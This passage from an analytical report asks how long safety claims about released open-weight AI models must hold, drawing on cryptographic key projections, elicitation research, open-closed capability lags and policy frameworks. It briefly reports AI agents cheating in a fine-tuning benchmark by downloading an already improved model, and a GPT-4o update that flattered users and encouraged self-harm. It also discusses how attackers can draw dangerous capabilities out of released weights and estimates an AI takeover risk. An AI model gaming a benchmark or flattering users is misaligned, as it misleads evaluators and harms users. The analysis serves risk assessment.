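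The original release also adds little risk by that point, because attackers could get the capability without it. Falling computing costs, rather than the release, may then have made the inability claim false by bringing the capability within its stated budget.

### How attackers' money grows

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that attackers' budgets double every ten years, without adjusting for inflation. On the same basis, the computing power a dollar buys grows 45% a year rather than 49%. Together, these trends increase an attacker's computing power about 1.55-fold a year, or ninefold in five years. Larger budgets contribute a factor of only 1.4 to the five-year increase.

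This reasonably describes one organisation getting richer along with the economy, but it doesn't account for a richer organisation becoming interested in attacking. In the 1996 study, the small business had $10,000 and the big company had $10 million. At one doubling per decade, the small business would need a century to reach $10 million, but a big company could decide to attack at any time.

Spending on AI chips shows how quickly computing budgets can grow. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $4 billion in early 2023 and $60 billion at the end of 2025, a 16-fold increase in less than three years. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, spending would have grown by about a fifth. These are purchases by technology companies, so they don't directly measure spending by criminals or hostile states, and no comparable series seems to exist for attackers. Factoring offers a smaller example that is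 closer to code-breaking. After RSA-250 was factored in 2020, nobody set a new general-purpose record for more than six years. Two were then set in September 2026, one of them using computing worth $414,000.

A projection can handle such jumps better by letting each attacker's budget grow slowly, repeating the calculation for a richer attacker, and separately judging how likely one is to appear. Averaging the jumps into a faster yearly rate would give the wrong budget in almost every year, too high before a rich attacker appears and too low afterwards. For open-weight models, the judgment about richer attackers has to include companies that might publish a retrained model. Even if such a company loses interest after a year and stops spending, other people will still have the weights it released.

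## How better elicitation raises what a fixed model can do

Better elicitation, the counterpart of cryptanalytic progress, lets an attacker get more out of the same weights even if computing gets no cheaper. A better factoring method only lowers the cost of a result that was always possible, whereas better elicitation can also raise the highest score anyone has got from a model on any budget. But it may achieve nothing if the model lacks the knowledge the task requires, so it matters whether a method only draws out what a model has learned or adds something new.

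### Gains measured in training computation

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure very different methods in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher with a new method. If a model without the method would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

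In one example, researchers trained a second model to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct. The first model wrote 100 answers to each problem and submitted the one that the judge rated highest. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the method helped the smaller model at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

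For methods without such a pair of models, the equivalent increase in training computation was sometimes estimated by interpolation. For example, a better way of training the judge raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. On the same test, about 200 times as much training computation had raised the score by 20 points, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

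Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp cost about $9 million to train, by the earlier estimate. With a gain of 5, an attacker might spend under $90,000 on computing to make it match, on some tasks, a model that cost $45 million.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. A gain can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test. For one combination of methods, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 1.2 million on maths problems, and they concede that some estimates look implausibly high.

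Researchers can't simply multiply the gains from different methods. Teaching a model to use tools gave a gain of over 20 on some tests, asking it to reason step by step gave one of over 9, and the judge gave one of over 26. Multiplied together, these would make a $9 million model equal to one costing $42 billion. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further method adds less, but they didn't have the data to check.

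The compute-equivalent gain also differs from r in Lenstra and Verheul's formula. r describes how fast better methods lower the cost of a fixed result. A gain of 20 means that an attacker without the method would have needed a model trained with 20 times as much computation, not that her dollar goes 20 times as far.

### What each channel needs and what it can add

| Channel | What the attacker needs | Can it add knowledge? |
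|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model and some skill | Only what she puts in the prompt |
| Tools | Software and sources the model can consult | Yes, from outside the weights |
| More computing at run time | Money and a way to recognise good answers | No |
| Better fine-tuning methods | GPUs, data and expertise | Yes, but slowly |
| Training data from stronger models | Access to a stronger model | Yes, some of what that model knows |
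| Combination with other models | Models with different strengths | Yes, for the combined system |
| Automation by AI agents | A capable agent and some GPU time | Yes, if the agent finds or creates suitable data |

A model that has had only its initial training can often do more than its test scores suggest, because it doesn't answer in the required form. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured four small models of this kind on seven tests, covering maths, science, coding and other skills. With the same weights, the models averaged 7.5% when they received only the questions and 18.1% when the prompt included a few examples and left out the usual chat formatting.

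Tools can give a model abilities that its weights lack. In an early case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model with 6.7 billion parameters learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at factual, mathematical and date-related questions. The tools available to a model can keep improving after its release.

An attacker can get better results from a fixed model by using more computing at run time, such as by having the model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. On a set of programming problems, a 300-million-parameter model that made a million attempts beat a 9-billion-parameter model that made a thousand. This works well in programming because a computer can test the answers. It works less well if checking an answer takes several weeks in a laboratory, and it can't help if the model never produces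 a correct answer.

Cheaper chips also bring more elicitation methods within an attacker's budget. A method that is too expensive in 2026 because it needs 200 times as much computing per answer may be affordable in 2031. Because hardware and elicitation gains are not independent, a projection that multiplies their separate growth rates has to avoid counting the same gain twice.

**Fine-tuning methods.** Fine-tuning is better at changing how a model uses its knowledge than at teaching it a new subject. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during initial training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than they relearn familiar ones. A model may recite a new fact easily but struggle to use it. In the study's own experiments, which taught models twenty facts one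 after another, varied examples did more than strict repetition to help the models apply a new fact to unseen questions. A better training recipe can therefore add knowledge, but someone still has to supply the facts and present them in enough different ways.

Stronger models can write training examples for weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues discuss a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although they estimate that ChatGPT took ten times as much computation to train. The smaller model's additional training used about 2.5% as much computation as its original training.

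The method requires a teacher model stronger than the student, so it can't help the strongest model much. But a model rarely stays the strongest for long. A developer who releases a leading model in 2026 may find no suitable teacher for the release tests, while an attacker in 2029 may have dozens to choose from. Release-day tests are therefore most likely to underestimate the gains from training on stronger models' data.

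An attacker can also use several models together, for example by having one plan a task, another carry it out and a third check the result. The other models can supply knowledge that the released model lacks. But if another freely available model supplies all the dangerous knowledge, the older release adds little risk. Combining models matters most when each contributes something the others lack.

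Modifying a model used to require someone who could prepare data and write and debug training code. Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this work. They gave each agent a small model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model's programming. It looked for training data on the web, wrote a filter to exclude the test questions, and started a training run that turned out to be too long. It then cut the dataset to a tenth of its size and tried again. After a little over nine hours, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The agent cost $4.62, and the GPU would have cost at most $30 to rent.

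Some agents cheated in the experiment by downloading a version of the model that its developer had already improved. An attacker would be free to do the same.

Open-weight agents are also getting better at improving other models. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, trained the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 350 records of model-training experiments. They kept only experiments that closed more than half of the gap between the original model and its developer's improved version, and they did not train GLM-5.3 on the poor decisions in those records. Its score on a newer version of the test for this skill rose from 36.56 to 48.24. An attacker can run an open-weight agent on her own hardware, where no provider can refuse the job or close her account.

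### One model, two scores on the same day

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

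The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
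| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain the higher scores. An evaluator who used only the standard harness at the low setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98% for about half the money.

This comparison shows how sensitive a score is to the harness, but it doesn't give a rate of improvement, because both harnesses existed on the same day. Comparing scores from different harnesses can create a false trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

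Astra is a closed model, and OpenAI designed the context-management features that the Provider Adapter uses. An attacker with an open-weight model might not find an equally good harness. The harness's effect also varies between models. In Rank and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative, while Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well with Anthropic's software and the alternative.

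### Old models retested with new methods

To measure progress in elicitation, researchers would have to apply the best methods from two different years to the same old model and compare the results. Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement to future research. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured it directly, but two sets of results come close.

The four small models in *PostTrainBench* form an accidental series, because each new agent works on the same weights with the same ten hours of GPU time. All scores are averages over the seven tests:

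| Who or what modified the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody, questions only | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% |
| Nobody, with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best result in March 2026 | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 with ANDES, June 2026 | 33.4% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

*ANDES* (June 2026) reports that GLM-4.7 scored 7.5% with standard agent software, which means it hadn't improved any of the four models it was given. With a new harness and a tool for creating training data, the same agent scored 33.4%, above Claude Opus 4.7's 28.6%. The agent's weights and the four models' original weights were the same in both cases.

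But the series mostly measures how well agents can replace experts. The developers' own versions, which anyone could download, had reached 51.1% before the first agent started, so the best result available to an attacker hardly rose during these nine months. But she needed less skill to produce a modified model herself. The best result did rise on narrow tasks. For example, one agent brought a model to 89% at calling other software correctly, compared with 67% for Google's version, which had to be good at many other things.

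The other set of results covers far more models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 modified models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they drew a curve through the scores that only the best 2% exceeded, as a function of the computation that went into the original training, C:

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β log₁₀ C))

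Here q is the score on the curve, y₀ is the curve's lower limit, L is the distance from y₀ to the upper limit, and a and β set where and how steeply the curve rises. If people learn to get more out of a given amount of training, more than 2% of newer models should score above the old curve.

On four of the tests, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98% from one quarter to the next until early 2025. Most of a further 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026, also fell below the old curves. The main exception was a set of hard maths problems, where the curve kept rising, mostly for models whose original training used a lot of computation.

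This is the best evidence so far on the speed of elicitation, but some of the newer models also had better original training, so the rise in maths scores isn't all due to elicitation. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best maths score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates. Models of the same size can differ greatly in how much computation and what data went into them, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the performance of any fixed set of weights improved.

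The flat results on four tests are more convincing because they include the effect of better original training, and the best scores for a given amount of computation still barely moved. However, Zhang and colleagues put every model through the same standard test procedure, so their curves capture changes to the weights but not gains from custom tools, harnesses or thousands of repeated attempts.

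### Whether a yearly rate can be fitted

The agents' scores rose by 23.5 points in about nine months, and at that pace they would reach the developers' 51.1% in early 2027. This trend reflects the automation of known methods, and nobody knows how it would continue once agents had caught up with the experts.

To replace r in Lenstra and Verheul's formula, a rate would have to measure how quickly the cost of getting a given model to a given score falls. The agents' results hold GPU time fixed and let the score vary. Zhang and colleagues' curves leave out the cost of modifying a model. Davidson and colleagues' gains come from different models and tests, and their list of one-off improvements doesn't show how often new ones arrive.

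Even with the right data, a single rate for all tasks would be misleading. Progress has been fast in maths, but for tests that depend mainly on knowledge, the evidence is consistent with almost no yearly progress from changes to the weights. A dangerous task may need both knowledge and reasoning, in proportions that public test scores don't measure.

Lenstra and Verheul had about 30 years of factoring history to work from, and the rate of progress they assumed still turned out to be far too high. A projection for elicitation can only assume several rates and show how much the result depends on them.

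Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer to account for this uncertainty. A developer would treat measured capabilities as a lower bound and take precautions before a model reached the level the developer considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts. The buffer should be larger if elicitation improves quickly, but nobody has measured how quickly it improves.

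### The case for a ceiling

Elicitation can't draw out knowledge that a model never acquired. If developers remove a whole subject from a small model's training data, there may be little knowledge of it to elicit, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biological threats. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data this way works best for entire fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as rudeness.

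The agents' results fit this view. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the four small models' score from 1.5% to 75.9% at calling other software, which mostly requires learning a format. On graduate-level science questions, the models reached 25.5%, about the same as random guessing, and even the developers' own versions averaged only 36.2%. On difficult competition maths, the models scored 5.0% after ten hours of work by Opus, no better than when they were given a few examples in the prompt.

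Zhang and colleagues also found that models without further training already scored close to the curve on a broad test of knowledge, so fine-tuning had little left to draw out. The same kind of model started far below the curve in maths and following instructions.

Some methods may also be impossible to improve much further. Once people know to ask a model the same question 50 times and take the most common answer, there may not be a much better way to choose among the answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such gains may come only once.

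But the ceiling applies only to the weights, and an attacker can add documents or training data from a stronger model. The ceiling therefore protects best when the missing knowledge isn't written down anywhere and no other available model has it. It protects much less when the information is public and the hard part is reasoning about it, because later methods have improved reasoning the most.

### The case for jumps

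Elicitation methods are rarely specific to one model. When researchers discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, anyone could try it on any sufficiently large existing model. A sudden advance could therefore undermine many inability claims at once, as the attack on SIKE broke every version of that system.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of over 3,900 from the training that turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. They caution that this figure uses the same measure the training was meant to improve, and that many other tests showed no gain. The size of a gain can therefore vary greatly with what the model is used for.

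New ways to modify models also keep appearing. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes a skill directly into a model's weights instead of training the model on examples. On a task that requires tracking seven objects as they change places, a one-billion-parameter model scored over 99% after the agent's changes, compared with 15.6% after conventional fine-tuning with the same budget. The 99% figure is an average of only three of five attempts, and the task is a puzzle with an exact solution procedure, so the method may not extend to messy practical knowledge. But a developer who had tested only fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect such a result.

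Jumps in elicitation may affect large models more than small ones. Step-by-step reasoning and learning to use tools both worked better in larger models, and the curve for maths rose mainly where the original training had used the most computation. If this pattern continues, a small filtered model is safer than a large general one, because it has less to draw out and benefits less from new methods. A constant yearly rate would describe the large model's risk poorly.

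### Measurements that would decide between them

The most direct way to measure this would be to attack the same models every year. Testers would choose released models of different sizes, keep copies of the weights, and fix a target score and several dollar budgets. Each year they would use the methods, tools and helper models then available, and record the cost of the cheapest successful attack. A steady fall in that cost would give a usable value for r. Long flat periods followed by sudden drops would support jumps, and models that never reached the target would support a ceiling.

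Rather than wait, researchers could take a model from 2023, modify it once with that year's methods and once with those of 2026, and compare the costs. Small models would make this cheap. Rank and colleagues estimate that the GPU time for all 28 combinations of their four models and seven tests costs at most $840. The test questions would have to be unpublished, because old ones may have leaked into newer training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for such leaks in a 2025 maths competition and found no clear sign of inflated scores, but couldn't rule out a small effect.

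Testers could measure how much protection missing knowledge gives by providing the same documents to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. If the filtered model caught up, it had lacked only the information. If it stayed behind even after fine-tuning on the documents, more than missing information would be limiting it.

Testers could also apply each important new method to dozens of released models. If most of them improved by similar amounts, one discovery could invalidate claims about many models at once. If the gains depended mainly on what each model learned in its original training, developers could judge each model separately.

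Testers could add methods to one model one at a time and see whether the total gain levels off, as Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023. A plateau that held when other teams added their own methods would be good evidence of a ceiling for the methods known so far, but it couldn't rule out further gains from methods not yet invented.

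## How long a claim about released weights must hold

Every projection needs a final year. A hospital can work it out from how long a patient's file stays sensitive, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such date. The two main ways of choosing a final year imply that a claim about released weights matters either for less than a year or until society can cope with the capability, which could take much longer.

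### Published weights can't be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. A developer can remove the official copy of a model, which makes it much harder to get, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Withdrawal therefore reduces the number of attackers who have the weights but does not shorten the time available to the rest.

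A licence can't set an end date either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's licence, which prohibited military use of its open-weight models. Users in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

The last chance to correct a mistake comes before the weights are published. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had announced its model Kimi K3 but did not plan to publish the weights until the end of the month. British and American government testers published their first results on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A bad result at that stage can still persuade a developer to delay the release or change the model, but once the weights are out it can only serve as a warning.

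### Harvest now, decrypt later

The closest case in cryptography to released weights is a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, in which a thief steals an encrypted file, such as a hospital's, and keeps it until someone can decrypt it.

Lenstra wrote in his 2004 chapter that when researchers find a weakness in a symmetric cipher, its users can usually modify or replace it. Users of public-key systems have fewer alternatives, but they can often move to longer keys. These changes do not protect stored data that someone may already have copied, although that data must stay unreadable for as long as it is confidential.

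Lenstra warned that "disasters can always happen" and that nobody can fully guarantee long-term protection. He suggested allowing for future cryptanalytic progress when choosing the original key, which he considered acceptable as long as no disaster occurred. He also thought using his formula beyond about 2050 would stretch the imagination, so he had no dependable answer for a secret that has to last longer.

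The developer of an open-weight model must also allow in advance for all later growth in attackers' budgets. A model has no key to lengthen, so the developer can only require a wider gap on release day between what testers got the model to do and what would be dangerous.

Under Mosca's theorem, the formula in NIST's transition plan, some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret (X) plus the years needed to replace the encryption (Y) exceed the years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists (Z). A slow response makes the problem worse by increasing Y.

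Suppose a hospital's files must stay secret for 20 years, replacing its encryption system takes three years, and a quantum computer that can break the old system arrives in 21. A file encrypted today will be safe, because it stops being sensitive a year before the computer arrives. A file encrypted with the old system at the end of the third year must stay secret until year 23, so anyone who has copied it could read it two years too early. Every file encrypted with the old system during the last two years of the replacement is exposed.

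X is the number of years a developer's claim must hold, and Y is the time the developer needs to introduce stricter tests, during which it still releases models under the old ones. Z is the time until attackers can get the dangerous capability out of those models. If X is five years and Y is one, the last model released under the old tests must withstand attacks until six years from now, so Z must be at least six years. Y doesn't matter for weights that are already public, because no new procedure can change them.

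The main difference is that Z varies with the model and the attacker's budget, whereas a quantum computer would threaten all the vulnerable files at once. Z probably also gets shorter as developers publish stronger models, which start out closer to being dangerous.

The comparison with stolen files has a more serious weakness. A stolen file may contain a secret that exists nowhere else, but old weights can be replaced by newer ones. Someone who saves a model in 2026 and plans an attack in 2031 will probably use a newer model if a better one is free by then.

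How long an open-weight model stays useful to attackers depends on what other developers and governments do after its release. If governments restricted open releases in 2028, or if developers learned to filter dangerous material out of training data, a model from 2026 could remain the most useful one for attackers for many years.

### Until an equally capable model is free

From the marginal-risk point of view, a claim about released weights must hold until attackers can get the same capability from another freely available model. After that, the original release no longer adds risk, even if the claim turns out to be false.

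Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the index. The UK AI Security Institute reports its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

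| Source | What it compares | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
| UK AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | Leading models | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
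| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

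The gap also looks larger in points. It averaged eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch gives two more reasons it may have underestimated the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and closed-model companies don't always release their best models.

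UK AISI's results depend on task length. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when new. The institute's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek lags on long attacks.

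But UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might get better results than it did. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar overall judgement, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

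UK AISI also cautioned that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would match the unusually large gains that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. A partial answer came that autumn, when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, on building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about four months, but the result comes from a single benchmark and from a company that competes with the developers of open-weight models. Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is better evidence of its general hacking ability.

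All these figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is the right comparison only for some releases. If a company published a model as good as the best closed ones, attackers would get its capabilities perhaps four to seven months early. If a new model only matches the best open-weight models, its advantage may last a few weeks. After OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open-weight models within weeks.

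Attackers without expensive hardware have to wait longer for a replacement. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the performance of the best models. The release of a small, unusually capable model could therefore matter for about a year to an attacker with one gaming PC.

A general score also can't show that a replacement model has the particular capability an attacker wants. UK AISI warns against applying the results of its hacking tests to other fields, and none of these studies measures the lag in biology. A developer who wants to end the period on marginal-risk grounds should therefore name another free model and show that it can do the same dangerous task.

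The best argument for the marginal-risk view is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can use another one just as easily. Withholding it still harms people with good uses for it, such as start-ups, independent researchers, and organisations that can't send private data to an outside company. Defenders also benefit from open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

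A short period also makes projection much easier. At the rate of chip improvement Epoch found, an attacker's money buys about a quarter more computing after seven months, but 54 times as much after ten years. A seven-month period also leaves less time to discover a better elicitation method. The choice of final year can therefore matter more than the choice between two plausible growth rates.

### Until society can withstand the capability

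The marginal-risk view has a weakness when developers apply it repeatedly. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such a comparison relies on "a moving target", because every release joins the models that the next developer uses for comparison.

Suppose each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one already available, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, attackers have about 2.6 times as much help as they started with. Developers could prevent this drift by comparing every model with what was available in, say, 2025, but they would then be judging total risk against a fixed limit, which is no longer a marginal-risk argument.

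On the absolute view, a claim must hold until defences are good enough to prevent attackers who have the capability from doing serious damage. Competing models don't shorten this period, even if they make the original release irrelevant.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates the harm from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It puts this at about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this capability. Most of these deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people.

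A probability of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths, so the higher total must come from a larger probability or the chance of even worse pandemics. The essay describes the figure as very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter calculated that the figure would add about 4% to the average number of deaths from epidemics since 1900, adjusted for today's population.

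The essay values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. According to the essay, the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are probably not that large. On this estimate, the cost recurs every year until defences improve, so it makes little sense to stop counting after seven months just because another developer has published a similar model.

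The essay also describes what would end the period. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, including checks on buyers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but it would not be enough against models that help experts design new weapons. Only far more advanced biological defences would remove the risk completely, and the essay gives no date for them.

The necessary changes are easier to see in cybersecurity. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before all users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers could defend against this by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Hospitals and other organisations with old equipment can't adapt as quickly, and a critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang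 can change its tactics within a week.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The two views would give the same period if defenders could finish in four to seven months. Large security changes usually take much longer, although urgent repairs to a single program can take days. NIST found that earlier changes of cryptographic standard took 10 to 20 years.

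The best argument for the absolute view is that victims suffer the same harm whichever developer contributed most to it. A release also can't be undone if its developer was too optimistic. If every developer points to the others, nobody is responsible for the total, and society may never get enough time to prepare.

The view gives no date, and for some capabilities the defences may never be good enough. It also makes a single developer responsible for a risk that she can't reduce much alone. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models, and investment in society's defences.

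The essay on biological weapons does not oppose open release. It argues that open weights help independent researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of the dangers, and that this probably reduces the risk of AI systems taking control from humans by enough to outweigh the deaths. This conclusion depends on the author's estimate of about a 30% chance of such a takeover, and readers who think it much less likely would have little reason to accept the tradeoff. The essay also argues against opposing early releases just to set a precedent, since this would mean a hard political fight over models that may do more good than harm.

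The marginal-risk view concerns whether publishing a model makes things worse. It doesn't determine how long an inability claim must hold, because what a model can't do doesn't depend on its competitors. A developer who makes such a claim should therefore use the longer period. If nobody can estimate when defences will be ready, she can choose a number of years and state it, so that readers know when to stop relying on the claim. If she thinks other models will make the release stop mattering sooner, she should argue that separately.

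### What current rules say about later attackers

Existing rules recognise that people may modify a model after its release, but they leave the period open.

The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, appeared in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor the misuse of open-weight models, and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the models.

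The nearest equivalent to Lenstra's allowance for progress is the "safety margin" in the Code's chapter on safety and security. Developers who sign the chapter agree to include this margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that missed some of what a model can do, and attackers who get around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how many years of improvement to allow for or how fast to assume capabilities will grow, so one developer could follow it with a margin of six months and another with a margin of ten years.

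The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers models that are dangerous or "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. "Easily" suggests an attacker with a small budget, but the definition doesn't give an amount or a date, and a modification that is hard in 2026 may be easy in 2031.

The draft applies to marginal risk, which it describes as "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". It therefore takes the view that gives the shorter period, but its scope statement doesn't say when to compare the model with others. It also warns that organisations may be unable to simulate a real attacker's time, resources and expertise.

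The guidelines are voluntary and may never become final. They draw partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, the month the draft appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no steps after the public consultation closed on March 15, 2025. The White House has since introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but as of August 2026 it reportedly didn't cover open-weight models.

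OpenAI gave the simulated attacker in its gpt-oss study a seven-figure computing budget, but did not increase it for later years. Other developers of open-weight models have published less. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published only a framework for screening users' inputs. Without a public assessment, outsiders have no starting attacker budget to project from.

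Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but its policy has dealt more explicitly with later improvements. The 2023 version included a safety buffer like the one Davidson and colleagues describe and required new tests at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy, replacing the buffer with "informal forecasts" of how much further training and elicitation would raise the test results before the next full assessment. That assessment was due once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again.

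The three- and six-month periods are intervals between tests, so they don't establish how long a result should hold for weights Anthropic no longer controls. The 2024 version didn't include a growth rate either. It used elapsed time to account for improvements in elicitation because the company had no better way to measure them.

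## A worked projection for an open-weight release

A developer who has chosen a final year for an inability claim can project an attacker's means up to that year, much as Lenstra and Verheul did for keys. The projection below starts from a budget in dollars instead of the cost of breaking DES. It gives the release-day equivalent budget, which is what an attacker would have had to spend on the release date to match an attack T years later:

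E(T) = B × 2^(T/b) × 2^(12T/m) × g^T

B is the attacker's budget on release day. That budget doubles every b years, and the computing a dollar buys doubles every m months. The last factor covers better elicitation. If g is 2, each year's new methods halve the computing needed to get a given result from the same weights.

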